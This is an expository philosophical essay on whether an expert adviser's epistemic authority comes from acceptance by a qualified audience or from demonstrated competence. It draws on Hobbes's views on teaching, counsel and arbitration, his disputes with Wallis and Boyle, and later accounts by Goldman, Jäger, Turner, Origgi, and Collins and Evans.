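# What makes an expert adviser an authority: acceptance by a qualified audience or demonstrated competence

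## The question and the distinctions it needs

An expert adviser is a person or system that people consult because they think it knows a field better than they do. Patients consult doctors, courts hear engineers, and ministers ask economists. Most of those who ask are laypeople, meaning they lack the knowledge to check the adviser's claims directly. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that no amount of schooling can fix this, because each person believes too much, much of the relevant evidence is accessible only after long specialised training, and "intellect is too small and life too short". So people defer, which means they believe a claim, or act on it, because the adviser made it. Philosophers use the term epistemic authority for a standing that gives others reason to believe what one says, and they disagree about where that standing comes from. Some trace it to acceptance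 by an audience fit to judge, and others to the adviser's being more reliable than the person who asks, regardless of who accepts the adviser.

Two cases show how these views differ. In Greek myth, the god Apollo gave Cassandra, a daughter of the king of Troy, the power to foretell the future. When she refused him, he cursed her so that nobody would believe her. She warned the Trojans against the wooden horse, and they brought it inside the walls anyway. The second case is an imagined charlatan who knows no medicine but talks like a doctor. The physicians of a great city have admitted him to their college and send him their hard cases, and his patients take what he prescribes. Which of them has authority, Cassandra, who is right but not believed, or the charlatan, whom respected physicians believe although he is right only by luck?

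Ordinary speech supports both answers. People say that the Trojans should have listened to Cassandra, as if her word deserved belief all along. They also say, as a plain description, that she had no authority in Troy.

### Reasons to believe and duties to obey

The question is hard partly because "authority" has two meanings. Cassandra told the Trojans what would happen but claimed no right to give orders, so if she had any authority, it was over what they should believe. Practical authority is a right to direct what others do, as a commander or a court has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates the two by the kind of reason each supplies. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to adopt a belief, while a practical authority's directive is a reason to act. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, defines practical authority as the power to impose duties on another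 at will, and the duty can hold even when the directive was a mistake. A soldier whose officer sends him to the wrong bridge may still have to go, but a patient who learns that her diagnosis was wrong has no reason left to believe it.

Advisers also recommend actions, so advice can look somewhat like command. McMyler (2014), in *Theoretical Anarchism*, locates the difference in what the speaker offers as a reason. Someone who advises an operation points to considerations that would favour it even if nobody had mentioned them, and leaves the patient to draw the conclusion. Someone who commands offers the command itself as the reason, whatever the hearer thinks of its merits. Thomas Hobbes drew a similar distinction between counsel and command in the seventeenth century. Owens, in *What is the Problem with Authority*, adds that a person who does what the doctor advises has let the doctor make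 the decision, though nobody has commanded or obeyed; he thinks talk of doctor's orders is "a grumpy metaphor". Deference to an adviser can therefore affect someone's conduct as much as obedience does, but a patient who ignores good advice, however foolish that may be, has not disobeyed anyone, because she did not owe the adviser obedience.

A related distinction is between being *an authority* on a subject and being *in authority*. A geologist is an authority on earthquakes, while a mayor who orders an evacuation is in authority, with power that belongs to her office and passes to the next mayor. Viehoff imagines an office that should have gone to the wisest candidate but went to someone else by mistake. The person who holds the office has the power to decide, and the wisest candidate has only a complaint. One person can have both kinds of standing. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*,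 mentions the head of a fire department, who holds executive power because she knows more than others about fires and rescues. On Viehoff's analysis, her knowledge may be the reason the town should appoint her without being the reason the crew must obey her. Appointment makes someone a mayor, and the acceptance and competence accounts disagree about whether anything similar can make someone an authority on earthquakes.

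### Being an expert and passing for one

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes objective experts from reputational ones. He first defines an objective expert as someone who has more true beliefs about a field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because that majority may be ignorant, he adds that the expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs and be able to use them to answer new questions correctly. A reputational expert is someone many people believe to be an objective expert, whether or not he is one.

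The order of the two definitions matters. Grundmann recognises in *Experts* that defining an expert as someone with a reputation for being an expert would be circular. He avoids this by defining the reputation as one for judging a field better than the majority does. Such a reputation is a belief about competence, even in the charlatan's case, because his colleagues think he knows medicine.

Reputation and competence can each exist without the other. Grundmann cites charlatans and unrecognised scientific geniuses. Goldman (2016), in *Expertise*, gives the example of an expert who has just arrived in a town where nobody has heard of him. He also considers speakers who call a man an expert because of his caste or social position, without thinking his beliefs correct. His answer is that they adopt other people's point of view for the length of a conversation. That may be true in many cases,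 but the word can also be used in its speaker's own voice without implying that the expert's claims deserve belief. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, remarks that someone who does not believe in planetary influences can still recognise the astrologer Mystic Meg as an expert in astrology.

These examples settle more about expertise than about authority. Popowicz treats expertise as a quality a person has through training, skill and knowledge, and epistemic authority as a status one person has in relation to another. Someone could grant that Cassandra knew the future better than anyone in Troy and still deny that she was an authority *for* the Trojans.

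Authority divides along similar lines. An adviser has authority in fact when people treat the adviser's word as a reason to believe, and deserved authority when they are right to do so. The theologian Schubert Ogden says that one person is an authority in fact for another, by reason of knowledge, if the other believes what he says in some domain, or thinks it more probable, simply because he says it. A charlatan with believing followers meets this test, but Cassandra does not, because nobody believed her true prophecies. Political philosophers call this kind of authority *de facto*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a *de facto* state as one that people generally obey because enough of them think it has authority in the full sense. Jäger uses the term for nearly the reverse, an adviser who really is superior whatever anyone believes.

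Nobody doubts that a charlatan has authority in fact if people believe him. An acceptance account that only described whom people believe would be compatible with a competence account. The two conflict when someone claims that acceptance by the right audience makes authority deserved.

### Three questions

Many arguments about experts fail to separate three questions: what makes someone an epistemic authority, when a layperson ought to defer, and how a layperson can tell who the authorities are. Jäger distinguishes them as the questions of explication, deference and identification, though his question about deference is mainly how much an authority's view should count, up to the point where it replaces the hearer's own reasons. Philosophers call this replacement preemption.

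One of Goldman's examples shows why the first two questions need separate answers. A driver resting in his parked car with his eyes closed hears someone nearby calling out the make and colour of each passing car, and he has a fair reason to believe what he hears. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and not facing the road. He no longer has that reason, but the speaker was no better placed a minute earlier, so only the driver's evidence has changed. Likewise, the charlatan's patient may be sensible to take his word, and a Trojan who knew nothing of Cassandra's earlier prophecies may have been sensible to ignore her latest, but neither fact shows what makes someone an authority.

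Goldman finds the problem of identifying authorities in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a sham. Laypeople have no opinions about medicine, or none firm enough to test the doctor's against, so they must rely on indirect evidence. Jurors do the same with eyewitnesses: a juror who did not see the crime can still find out whether the witness was at the scene and how good her eyesight is. Goldman asks whether laypeople can vet experts by comparable means. An obvious method to try is finding out what other doctors think of the doctor.

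Physicians' acceptance of a colleague could be either evidence of his authority or the ground of it. As evidence, it would work like the hallmark on a silver spoon, which is reliable where the assay office does its job but can't turn a tin spoon into silver. Such acceptance would help a patient tell whom to believe, but it would not explain what makes anyone worth believing. As the ground, it would work like the acceptance of a banknote, which is money because people take it. To tell the two roles apart, suppose that the physicians changed their minds overnight, having learned nothing new about him. If their acceptance was evidence, patients would lose a sign of whom to believe but he would be as good a doctor as before, whereas if it was the ground, he would lose his authority.

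Confusing the roles leads to mistakes. One is to conclude that the public should trust someone as an expert because it already does. Another appears in an objection to Goldman's definition of expertise by true belief. Critics object that it may take decades, or even centuries, to learn which of a person's beliefs were true, and so whether the person was an expert. Goldman replies that a fact can be hard to discover and still be a fact. His reply is sound, because the objection is about how to identify experts and the definition is about what they are. But it doesn't help a patient who has to choose a surgeon within days.

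The answer to one question can constrain the answer to another even when the questions are separate. Viehoff argues that an expert's superior reliability gives another person a duty to obey only if that person can identify the expert reliably enough. Otherwise, choosing whom to follow presents much the same difficulty that following an expert was supposed to spare them. On this argument, being able to recognise an expert is a condition of having a duty to obey one, but it does not make the expert reliable. For example, the Trojans may have had no duty to obey Cassandra if they could not recognise her foresight, even though she had it.

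### The two accounts

On the acceptance account, an expert's authority rests on recognition by a qualified audience. Goldman quotes the philosopher Matt Stichter's reply to anyone who declares himself an expert: "Only if we say you are". Accounts differ over whose acceptance counts. The qualified audience may be hearers who can follow a proof, fellow specialists, or the public that will live with the advice. In the limiting case the audience is one person, as in a view Jäger describes, on which an adviser is an authority for a given person just when that person believes the adviser is in a substantially better position to know. Oddly, this view allows two people to each be the other's authority on the same matter. On all these versions, Cassandra has no authority. The charlatan has it as long as his physicians count as a qualified audience, and a defender of the account who dislikes that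 result has to explain why they don't count.

On the competence account, authority rests on superior reliability or knowledge, whether or not anyone recognises it. Goldman compares the expert with most people and adds a threshold that does not depend on comparison. Jäger compares the adviser with the person advised, so a grandmother who knows little ichthyology can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe (an example he takes from Michel Croce). He also requires the gap to be substantial, so someone who is right 80 per cent of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78 per cent of the time. Two people cannot be each other's authority on the same matter at the same time, since each would have to be superior to the other. On this account Cassandra has authority and the charlatan does not, though whether she counts as an expert may depend on the source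 of her competence. Viehoff requires only reliable judgement, however a person comes by it, so a prophetess can qualify. Grundmann has a stricter view of who is an expert. He excludes a man who can answer any mathematical question correctly, but only by asking a friend who is a famous mathematician. For him, it would therefore matter whether Cassandra saw the future herself or only heard about it from Apollo.

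Some philosophers require both competence and recognition. Jäger favours a definition on which the layperson must correctly believe that the adviser is in a substantially better position to know. Popowicz requires that an authority have the skills of a practice and that the other person recognise those skills. By that standard, neither Cassandra, whom nobody believes, nor the charlatan, who lacks the skill, has authority.

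## Hobbes on how an adviser's knowledge is recognised

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) is best known for arguing that people need a sovereign with almost unlimited power to keep them from war with one another. He also thought hard about how people recognise knowledge, because writers on law and policy contradicted one another and England was heading for civil war. Some of his remarks sound like an acceptance account. He treats universal agreement as a sign of knowledge, and he wants people who disagree to submit to an arbitrator. But elsewhere he denies that any number of people can make a conclusion certain by approving it.

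### Teaching and persuasion

In *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* (1640), Hobbes divides learning into mathematical and dogmatical. Mathematical learning involves comparing figures and motions, and nobody stands to lose by the truth about them. Dogmatical learning, which includes justice and policy, involves comparing people and interferes with their rights and profits, so everything in it is open to dispute. Hobbes hoped to rebuild politics on principles that people's passions would not lead them to attack. Sorell, in *Appeals to Experience in Hobbes’s Science of Politics*, calls such a scientific politics particularly ambitious, because politics is always disputed and a science is supposed to be free from dispute.

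In chapter 13 Hobbes contrasts teaching with persuasion. To teach is to produce in a hearer the same conceptions that the speaker has, beginning from something in experience and making sure that the conceptions accompany the words. A hearer who follows then has what Hobbes calls evidence, and knows the conclusion. Without that evidence there is only persuasion, in which a speaker who has no more than "bare opinion" passes it on to the hearer. Suppose a teacher proves that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles by drawing a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side and showing that the three angles fit together along it. A student who follows each step knows the result, while one who takes the teacher's word for it has only a true opinion. A student who has been taught successfully therefore no longer needs to defer to the teacher, at least on that point.

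According to Hobbes, an onlooker can tell exact teaching from persuasion by an "infallible sign", which is "that no man hath ever taught the contrary". A large majority is not enough, because truth is commonly "on the side of the few, rather than of the multitude". His thought seems to be that when many people have examined a question and none of them differ, the likely explanation is that they have all seen the proof. When they disagree, some of them have not seen it, and the size of each side does not show which. This would explain why he doesn't treat near-unanimity as almost as good a sign as unanimity, which may otherwise seem odd.

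Hobbes's evidence is the contrast between geometers and moralists. Geometers gave the world navigation, maps, timekeeping and sound building, and Hobbes claims that nobody had ever heard of a controversy over any of their conclusions. Writers on morals and government had filled endless volumes and multiplied the disputes they meant to settle. None of them claimed to know more than Aristotle had taught two thousand years earlier, yet every man thought he knew as much about the subject as any other. Hobbes attributes the difference to method. The geometers, whom he calls *mathematici*, start from principles plain to "the meanest capacity" and proceed by small steps. The moralists, whom he calls *dogmatici*, take their maxims from education, custom and the authority of other men, and press others to accept them without demonstration.

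The sign is weaker than the word "infallible" suggests. One stubborn person who teaches the contrary removes it, however bad his reasons. Hobbes says that where people who have discussed a question differ, they do not know what they teach. Taken strictly, this denies knowledge even to the few who are right. Agreement can also have causes other than proof, and Hobbes knew that people can agree and be wrong, since two chapters later he mentions "consent in some error gotten by custom". There he also objects to appeals to the wisest nations, because nobody has agreed who should judge which nations are wisest. Anyone who has to pick a qualified audience risks the same regress.

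### Certain and uncertain signs

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes offers a test that a single hearer can apply. A certain sign that someone has a science is that he can teach it, meaning he can clearly demonstrate its truth to another person. The sign is uncertain when "only some particular events answer to his pretence", even if events bear him out on many occasions. Hobbes therefore ranks the ability to teach above a track record, which later researchers would score to measure expertise.

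The ranking follows from his distinction between science and prudence. Prudence is experience, a memory of what has followed what, while science is knowledge of why one thing follows from another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes' Philosophy of Science* illustrates prudence with someone who has cooked hundreds of dishes and can predict from a list of ingredients whether the next will taste good. The cook assumes the new dish resembles the old ones, so an unfamiliar ingredient may make the prediction wrong. Hobbes similarly says the signs of prudence are all uncertain, because nobody can observe and remember every circumstance that might change the outcome. He compares a naturally skilful swordsman with one who has also learned, for every posture, where he can strike and where his opponent can. He considers both skills useful but calls only the second infallible. A man who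 trusts a fencing master's false rules is worse off than either swordsman, because he attacks an opponent who kills or disgraces him.

On this ranking, Cassandra's prophecies could be only an uncertain sign of her knowledge, however many came true, because she could not show the Trojans why Troy would fall. The charlatan has no certain sign either, because he cannot demonstrate anything about medicine by citing his colleagues' approval.

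The certain sign is rare, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Hobbes thought people could know the actual causes only of things they make themselves. They draw geometric figures and set up commonwealths, so geometry and politics allow demonstration. They did not make the human body or the weather, so in physics they can know only what the causes may be. Even the best physician, therefore, could not show the certain sign for most of what he tells his patients. People judging him, or most other expert advisers, have to choose among uncertain signs.

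A hearer who wrongly thinks he has followed a proof may feel as sure as one who has followed it. Hobbes requires the teacher to demonstrate the *truth* of his science, so a convincing but faulty lesson does not qualify. But the sign is then certain only for a hearer who can tell a demonstration from an imitation of one.

### Why outsiders miss it

In chapter 10 Hobbes calls the sciences "small powers". A person's power is his present means of getting some future good, and much of it comes from other people's opinions of him. A reputation for prudence is power because people willingly put themselves in the hands of those they think prudent, and eloquence is power because it is "seeming prudence". Science brings little power of this sort because only people who have largely attained it can recognise it in someone else. Fortifications and engines of war bring power because everybody can see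 what they do. But the public credits the craftsman who made them rather than the mathematics behind them, which Hobbes compares to mistaking the midwife for the mother.

A remark in the same chapter fits an acceptance account. Hobbes says that a man's worth is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power, and that "not the seller, but the buyer determines the price". But he later distinguishes worth from worthiness, which is a particular fitness or ability. The person worthiest to be a judge or a commander is the one with the qualities the job requires, whatever others think of him and even if he has no right to the post. In these terms, the charlatan has high worth as a physician but no worthiness, while Cassandra has the worthiness of a seer even though nobody in Troy would pay for her services.

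A ruler who needs advisers faces this problem. In chapter 30 Hobbes observes that recognising who knows the rules of an art takes a good deal of knowledge of that art, and that people with such knowledge need advisers much less. He then says that the best signs of knowing an art are long practice in it and "constant good effects", although he had ranked a track record lower in chapter 5. The two chapters are consistent if he ranks signs in chapter 5 by how much they prove to someone able to interpret them, and in chapter 30 picks the best of those that an outsider can interpret. He does not count wealth or noble birth as signs of political knowledge, since nobody would expect a lord to plan a fortress well because of his ancestry, and Hobbes thinks politics is the harder study.

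### The arbitrator

Even people who can follow a demonstration sometimes disagree about whether an argument is one. Hobbes's example is a disputed account. The most practised arithmetician can add wrongly, and although reason itself is always right, neither one person's reason nor a group's "makes the certainty". An account is not correct "because a great many men have unanimously approved it". Since there is no natural judge, the parties must agree on an arbitrator and accept his decision, or they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided. Hobbes criticises people who demand that right reason decide but mean their own. He compares them to card players who, after trumps have been declared, treat whatever suit they hold most of as trumps.

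Two merchants might disagree over whether one owes the other £38 or £40. If their arbitrator says £40, the debtor must pay it because he agreed to abide by the decision, even if the bills add up to £38. The merchants' acceptance gives the arbitrator practical authority over them, but it doesn't change what the bills add up to. He can have this authority without being better at adding than they are, though they would be sensible to choose someone who is.

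Neither an arbitrator nor a sovereign can change what the merchants' bills add up to, but in some other matters their decisions set the rule. Hobbes thinks that people call things good because they desire them, and that the things themselves supply no common rule of good and evil. Where people set up an arbitrator by consent, his sentence becomes the rule. Law depends on a decision too. The jurist Edward Coke had described law as an "artificial perfection of reason" that lawyers gain by long study. Hobbes replies that long study may confirm mistakes, and that the sovereign's command makes law. A legal scholar can help people avoid disputes, but what he offers "is but advice", and the judge has to tell them what the law is.

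### Counsel and command

Hobbes devotes chapter 25 to the difference between advice and commands, which people confuse because both can take the form "do this". Like McMyler, he distinguishes them by the reason the hearer is given to act, which is the speaker's will alone in a command and the hearer's benefit in advice. A person may be obliged to obey a command, for instance because he has covenanted to do so. Advice creates no obligation, since the harm of ignoring it falls on the person who ignores it, and if he covenants to follow it, it becomes a command. A ruler who asks for advice cannot fairly punish the adviser for giving it, because asking permits the adviser to say what he thinks best.

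Hobbes adds, less convincingly, that commands aim at the speaker's benefit and counsel at the hearer's. A lifeguard who orders swimmers out of the water may be thinking only of them. Hobbes would answer that everyone's will aims at some good to himself, but that would be equally true of counsellors. His contrast between the reasons for obeying a command and for following counsel still holds, since the lifeguard expects the swimmers to come out because she told them to.

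Hobbes thinks counsel works through reasons, so he wants counsellors whose reasons are sound and clearly conveyed. Their interests must not conflict with those of the person they advise. They must reason strictly and speak plainly, avoiding metaphors that stir up passion and inferences that rest only on examples or the authority of books. They also need both experience and long study of the particular business. Nobody has this for everything a state does, so nobody is presumed to be a good counsellor on all of it. On foreign affairs they must also have seen the treaties and the intelligence from abroad, which requires the ruler's permission. This is the one respect in which a kind of acceptance helps to make a good counsellor, and it helps only by giving access to information.

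Hobbes also tells the ruler to hear counsellors separately. In an assembly, many people say aye or no because an eloquent speaker has moved them or because they fear seeming slow, and the ruler cannot keep interrupting to test their reasons. Hobbes compares a man who depends on the majority of such a council to someone being taken to the ball in a wheelbarrow by good players who each push their own way. He thinks the man would do better to use his own judgement alone. If Hobbes is right, unanimous advice from an assembly may show only that its members influenced one another.

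In the same chapter, Hobbes holds that where there are infallible rules, such as those geometry provides for engines and buildings, "all the experience of the world cannot equal" the counsel of someone who knows them. Without such rules, the person with the most experience in that kind of business judges best. A mason who has built vaults all his life should therefore defer to someone who can calculate whether the next one will stand. But a king cannot calculate how a foreign prince is likely to take an insult, so an old ambassador is the better adviser on that question.

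### Does acceptance make the authority?

Hobbes does not use the term epistemic authority, and one can read him as an acceptance theorist only by conflating passages about different questions. An onlooker can use the no-controversy sign to identify people who know what they teach. Hobbes explains the geometers' agreement by their method, so their agreement is a result of their knowledge and evidence of it. The arbitrator, by contrast, has a practical authority that ends the quarrel, and the merchants can accept his sentence without either of them changing his mind about the sum.

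What makes an adviser worth believing is a separate question, and Hobbes's remarks count against acceptance as the answer. If truth is commonly with the few, as he says, the approval of the many cannot be what makes a claim true. Unanimous approval cannot make it true either, if a sum that everyone has approved may still be wrong. These remarks are about claims, and Hobbes never turns them into a definition of an authority. But if a crowd's approval cannot make a sum correct, it would be strange if it could make someone reliable at sums.

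Hobbes is cautious about when to defer. In chapter 7 he says that believing someone involves an opinion about what the man says and an opinion about the man himself, that he is honest and able to know the truth. Even when both opinions are correct, they yield belief and not knowledge. He compares a reader who takes conclusions on trust to a householder who adds up his bills without checking what each one is for, and says that such a reader "does not know anything, but only believeth". He does not rule out taking advice, but he calls it folly, in business where there is no infallible science, to give up one's own judgement for general maxims found in books. His counsellors supply arguments on which the person advised deliberates "within himself", as Hobbes puts it in the earlier treatise, so their advice is not meant to preempt the hearer's own reasons.

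Hobbes's definition of teaching gives the acceptance reading better support. On this definition, a person teaches only if a hearer comes to know something, so a geometer whom nobody can follow is not a teacher, whatever he knows. But not every hearer's refusal counts against the teacher. Hobbes says that if he reasons correctly and fails to convince people who are too sure of themselves to consider what he says, "the fault is not mine but theirs". So the audience that matters is one that pays attention, and it accepts a proof because the proof is good.

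For Hobbes, agreement is essential only in settling what words mean. He defines reasoning as reckoning the consequences of general names "agreed upon" for marking and signifying thoughts. People who mean different things by "line" cannot check each other's proofs about lines. They have to agree on their definitions before one can demonstrate anything to another, but what follows from the definitions does not depend on their agreement.

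### Wallis and the circle

Hobbes claimed in 1640 that geometry was free of controversy, but his own geometry became controversial in 1655, when he published *De Corpore*. The book included an attempt to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. John Wallis, the Savilian Professor of Geometry at Oxford, published a detailed refutation the same year. Hobbes replied in 1656 with *Six Lessons to the Professors of Mathematiques*, published further constructions, and was still defending his geometry in the last years of his life. Other mathematicians also rejected his proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his many attempts on the circle among the likely reasons his contemporaries stopped taking his work outside politics seriously, and describes them as contributing to his exclusion from the Royal Society, the scientific society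 founded in London in 1660.

Hobbes does badly by his own tests. The absence of controversy, one sign of knowledge, was missing on both sides, since he and Wallis taught contrary things. He could answer that truth is usually with the few, but the test in *Leviathan* is harder to answer, because he could not demonstrate his result to another person, even though the people he failed to convince were among those best able to follow a demonstration. Four years before the quarrel began, he had asked who could be "so stupid as both to mistake in geometry, and also to persist in it" once someone had shown him the error.

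Hobbes could have said that the fault lay with his hearers, but Wallis had gone through his proofs in detail, so it would be hard to accuse Wallis of not weighing them. Wallis could also have said the same of Hobbes. Hearing each man complain that the other would not listen would not have helped a layperson choose between them.

Hobbes and Wallis disagreed partly because they did not share definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes refused to count Euclid's definitions among the principles of geometry because they did not include the causes by which a figure comes to be. He thought a line should be defined by the motion of the point that makes it. He also objected to lines without breadth, arguing that nature contains no such bodies. On his own theory, two people who differ over names in this way cannot settle a proof by reasoning together and need an arbitrator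 they both accept, which he and Wallis never found.

The definitions help to explain why neither man convinced the other, but Hobbes's result is still wrong. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that pi is transcendental, which means that the circle cannot be squared with compass and straightedge. Wallis didn't have that proof and rejected Hobbes's constructions because he found mistakes in them. The mathematicians' refusal to accept the proofs was good evidence that Hobbes was wrong, and a layperson would have done well to rely on it. But Hobbes was wrong because of the mistakes themselves, which would have been there even if every professor in Europe had missed them. His maxim about the few didn't help him here, because a lone thinker is in the minority whether he is right or mistaken.

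### Boyle's witnesses

Hobbes's dispute with Robert Boyle was partly about whether the right people had witnessed Boyle's experiments. Boyle, a leading figure in the early Royal Society, experimented with an air-pump, which drew the air out of a glass vessel, and published his results in 1660. Hobbes attacked them the next year in the dialogue *Dialogus Physicus*. He rejected Boyle's claim that air has a "spring", and as Sorell notes, he criticised both the experimental set-up and the probity of the people who first saw it. These witnesses were a selected group, not the general public. By Hobbes's standards for counsellors, his worry about them was fair, because people who share an interest in an enterprise may agree for reasons unrelated to what they saw.

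The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer made this complaint famous in *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985). *We Beg to Differ* sets out their account and its critics. On this account, Boyle established facts with three "technologies". The first was the pump. The second was a wordy, circumstantial style of writing that made readers feel they had witnessed the experiment. The third and most important was a community whose members agreed on what had happened. For Boyle, an experiment had force only if its witnesses assented to it, including those who only read about it. Shapin and Schaffer think Hobbes saw correctly that the society was neither public nor removed from the social controversies of its time. If they are right, Boyle relied on something like an acceptance account, and Hobbes noticed that the experimenters had chosen the audience.

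The witnesses may not have been central to the quarrel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes often accepted the experimenters' reports of what they saw. In one experiment they weighed a bladder inside the pump, and the speaker who represents Hobbes in the dialogue allows that the scale holding it sank, "their eyes bearing witness", but denies that they know why. They attributed the sinking to the natural gravity of the air, and he offers a different cause taken from his own geometry of motion. Hobbes held that a natural philosopher needs geometrical principles before he experiments, whereas Boyle wanted to reach an explanation only after repeated and careful trials.

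A bigger or fairer audience would not have settled that disagreement. Hobbes distinguishes knowledge of fact, which a witness needs, from knowledge of consequences, which a philosopher needs. If the society had admitted all of London, more people would have seen the scale sink, but Hobbes would have had no better account of the cause. *We Beg to Differ* cites the sociologist Bruno Latour's observation that Boyle sought agreement on facts without requiring agreement on their causes. Shapin and Schaffer could reasonably reply that deciding which kind of knowledge matters, and who may judge it, is a political question, but this shifts the dispute away from who was in the room. Hobbes's complaint about the selected audience therefore seems secondary to his case, though it may still have been justified.

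Rose-Mary Sargent disputes another of their claims, that the Royal Society invented this way of establishing facts. According to *We Beg to Differ*, she argues that the Society's trusted witnesses followed the model of English common law, which already relied on a community of such witnesses. Her argument suggests a more modest reading of what Boyle's audience was for, since a court uses witnesses' testimony to find out what happened and does not suppose that their agreement makes it so. Her argument does not show, however, that the audience was well chosen.

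## Later accounts that rest authority on acceptance

The dispute over Boyle's witnesses was partly about whether their agreement established facts or only reported them. Later accounts of authority raise a similar question about the people who accept an expert. Their acceptance may constitute the expert's authority, as votes make someone a member of parliament, or it may only make that authority effective, as a patient's trust lets a good doctor help. The accounts also differ on whose acceptance matters.

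### Hearers who want reasons

In a 1958 essay, the political scientist Carl Friedrich defined authority as a capacity for reasoned elaboration. People have it if they could support what they say with good reasons, even though they seldom have to. A pharmacist who tells a customer not to take two medicines together may add nothing more, but on Friedrich's definition she speaks with authority because she could explain how they interact. Hobbes's certain sign of knowledge was an actual demonstration, whereas Friedrich requires only the ability to give reasons. His requirement suits everyday advice better, since few customers want a detailed explanation.

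Friedrich's account seems to require more than acceptance, because a charlatan's patients may believe that he could explain his prescriptions when he has no explanation to give. But an explanation has to count as a reason for somebody. A rabbi can elaborate a ruling at length for people who accept the Talmud, and may have nothing to offer someone who doesn't. If good reasons are those that a community recognises, the community's beliefs are part of what makes the rabbi an authority. If they are reasons that support the conclusion whoever is listening, Friedrich's account is close to the competence account. Cassandra is not an authority on either reading, because all she could have told the Trojans was that she had foreseen what would happen.

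The political theorist Richard Friedman wrote about the distinction between being in authority and being an authority. Origgi (2015), in *What Is An Expert That A Person May Trust Her?*, quotes his view that someone is an authority when "his views or utterances are entitled to be believed". On this definition the authority must be deserved, but the definition doesn't specify where the entitlement comes from. One answer, often associated with Friedman, is that a speaker is an authority only if the speaker and the hearer already agree that there is something to know and what sort of person knows it.

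If two towns sit on the same fault, and one consults a seismologist while the other consults an oracle, shared beliefs explain why each town listens to its adviser. But if shared beliefs were enough to entitle an adviser to be believed, the oracle would have as good a claim as the seismologist, even though the same earthquake will hit both towns. The claim about shared beliefs is more plausible when it concerns argument. One resident cannot settle a dispute with another by citing the seismologist unless both already think that seismologists know about earthquakes. Shared beliefs therefore let people cite an authority to one another, but they don't settle whether she deserves to be believed.

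### Publics, followers and officials

A liberal democratic state is supposed to be neutral between its citizens' opinions, yet it pays for experts and gives their opinions special status. The social theorist Stephen Turner's *What is the Problem with Experts?* (2001) considers a solution based on the sociologist Robert Merton's idea of cognitive authority. This solution seems to leave the final decision to the people, because they accept or reject the experts' claims, and Turner points out that many claims to expertise fail to win acceptance. He then sorts experts into five types by audience, which Origgi summarises.

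| Who accepts the expert | Examples |
|---|---|
| Everyone in a society | Doctors and physicists |
| Certain individuals, who accept one person's expertise | Authors of self-help books, consultants |
| Only the members of the expert's own group | Theologians whose authority ends at the edge of their sect |
| The public, with support from parties who want it to accept the expert's opinions | Members of think tanks, researchers paid by foundations with a political agenda |
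| Bureaucracies with discretionary powers | Specialists in an administrative question, whose solutions officials then carry out |

The table records how widely each expert is accepted, which is a poor guide to how often the expert is right. A self-help author with a million readers may know less about grief than a chaplain unknown outside one hospital. But Turner's main concern is whether citizens can reasonably object to experts' influence, and acceptance is relevant to that. People can ignore a self-help book they dislike, but they can't opt out of advice that a specialist gives only to a ministry, because officials may act on it before the public has heard of it. Turner examines a type of expert who seems to escape the need for public legitimation, and concludes that expertise and liberal democracy can in principle coexist. On this view, acceptance makes an expert's influence legitimate,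 which is closer to a question about practical authority than to one about whom to believe.

Origgi gives acceptance a larger role. She calls expertise "delegated authority" and distinguishes experts from scientists. Scientists work in a community that produces and judges its own ideas. A scientist becomes an expert when other people defer to her in a decision that matters to them. For example, a geologist who publishes on faults becomes an expert once a town relies on her when deciding whether to evacuate. Her legitimacy in that role depends on a consensus among those with a stake in the decision, as well as on her colleagues.

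On this account, the role of expert depends on acceptance, because someone must delegate all or part of a decision before anyone can fill the role. But Origgi also requires that an expert hold special cognitive authority on the subject, which delegation does not supply. In one of her cases, Italian scientists met to estimate the chance of a destructive earthquake near L'Aquila and produced a report that, she says, clearly underestimated the risk. They later stood trial. Being consulted gave them the role of experts but did not improve their estimate. Her examples of experts outside mainstream science include dowsers, who claim to find water with a rod. If a dowser has cognitive authority because people think he can find water, then both of Origgi's conditions depend on acceptance.

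Barrotta and Gronda also separate scientists from experts and treat expertise as a relation of trust. They contrast their view with that of Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, who hold that people can be experts even if no one acknowledges them.

### Members of a specialist group

Collins and Evans belong among the acceptance theorists in one respect, because they identify experts by the standards of a group. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, they asked how far participation in technical decisions should extend beyond certified scientists. They wanted a theory of expertise that would sometimes call for more public involvement and sometimes for less. One of their cases is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, where radioactive fallout from Chernobyl landed on the hills. The farmers had no scientific credentials, but they knew how their sheep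 grazed, and government scientists needed that knowledge.

The usual signs of expertise can easily miss such people. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on the two sociologists' later book, lists credentials and track records among the book's indicators of expertise and gives a drawback for each. Credentials leave out experts who have none, and track records leave out people who are new to a public debate.

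Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, defines an expert as someone who has been socialised into an expert community. He holds that most of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they cannot write it down as rules. A novice picks it up by working and talking with people who already have it. Collins therefore treats acquiring an expertise and joining the group that has it as the same thing. Experts do not have to be right, so two physicists with the same training may disagree fiercely, and each may call the other a pretender, but both remain experts.

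The group has to let the novice in and talk to her, so acceptance plays a part in making her an expert. Afterwards she doesn't need its approval. If her colleagues turned against her over some theory, she would still have the skills and judgement she learned from them. The view therefore treats expertise as something she possesses, which is why Barrotta and Gronda object to it.

Collins leaves truth out because of an argument from the sociology of scientific knowledge, a movement that began in the early 1970s. Suppose a sociologist says that physicists believe a theory because it is true. He has no access to the truth except through what people believe, so he is in effect saying that he and the physicists believe the theory because they believe it. To avoid this circle, he should explain the belief as if its truth played no part in causing it. Collins adds that while scientists still disagree,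 an outside analyst is in no position to say which of them are right.

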